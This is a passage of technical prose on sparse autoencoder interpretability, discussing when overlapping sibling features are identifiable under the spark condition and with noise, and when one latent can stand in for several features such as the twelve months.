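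Without noise, the weaker spark condition is enough to make the strengths unique. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) explains that, for inputs with at most n active features, this condition requires every set of 2n directions to be linearly independent. Ten siblings at cosine 0.8 are linearly independent, so clustering alone doesn't violate it. Overlap matters more with noise, and *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists low overlap as one of the conditions that can make the strengths recoverable. Suppose one of two known siblings fires alone with strength 1, and every dimension has Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.3. The best possible classifier picks the wrong sibling about 15% of the time, compared with 1% for two perpendicular features. Averaging over many inputs can still reveal both directions, so a blend may be reasonable for reading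 a single input even when the dictionary could have learned the members.

The argument from similar meaning is different, because planted features have only the meaning the experimenter gives them. A cosine of 0.8 doesn't make two features interchangeable, since a later layer can ignore their shared part and respond only to the difference. Whether one latent can stand in for several features also depends on what the dictionary is used for. One latent for all twelve months is enough to detect that a text mentions a month, but it can't distinguish March from November.
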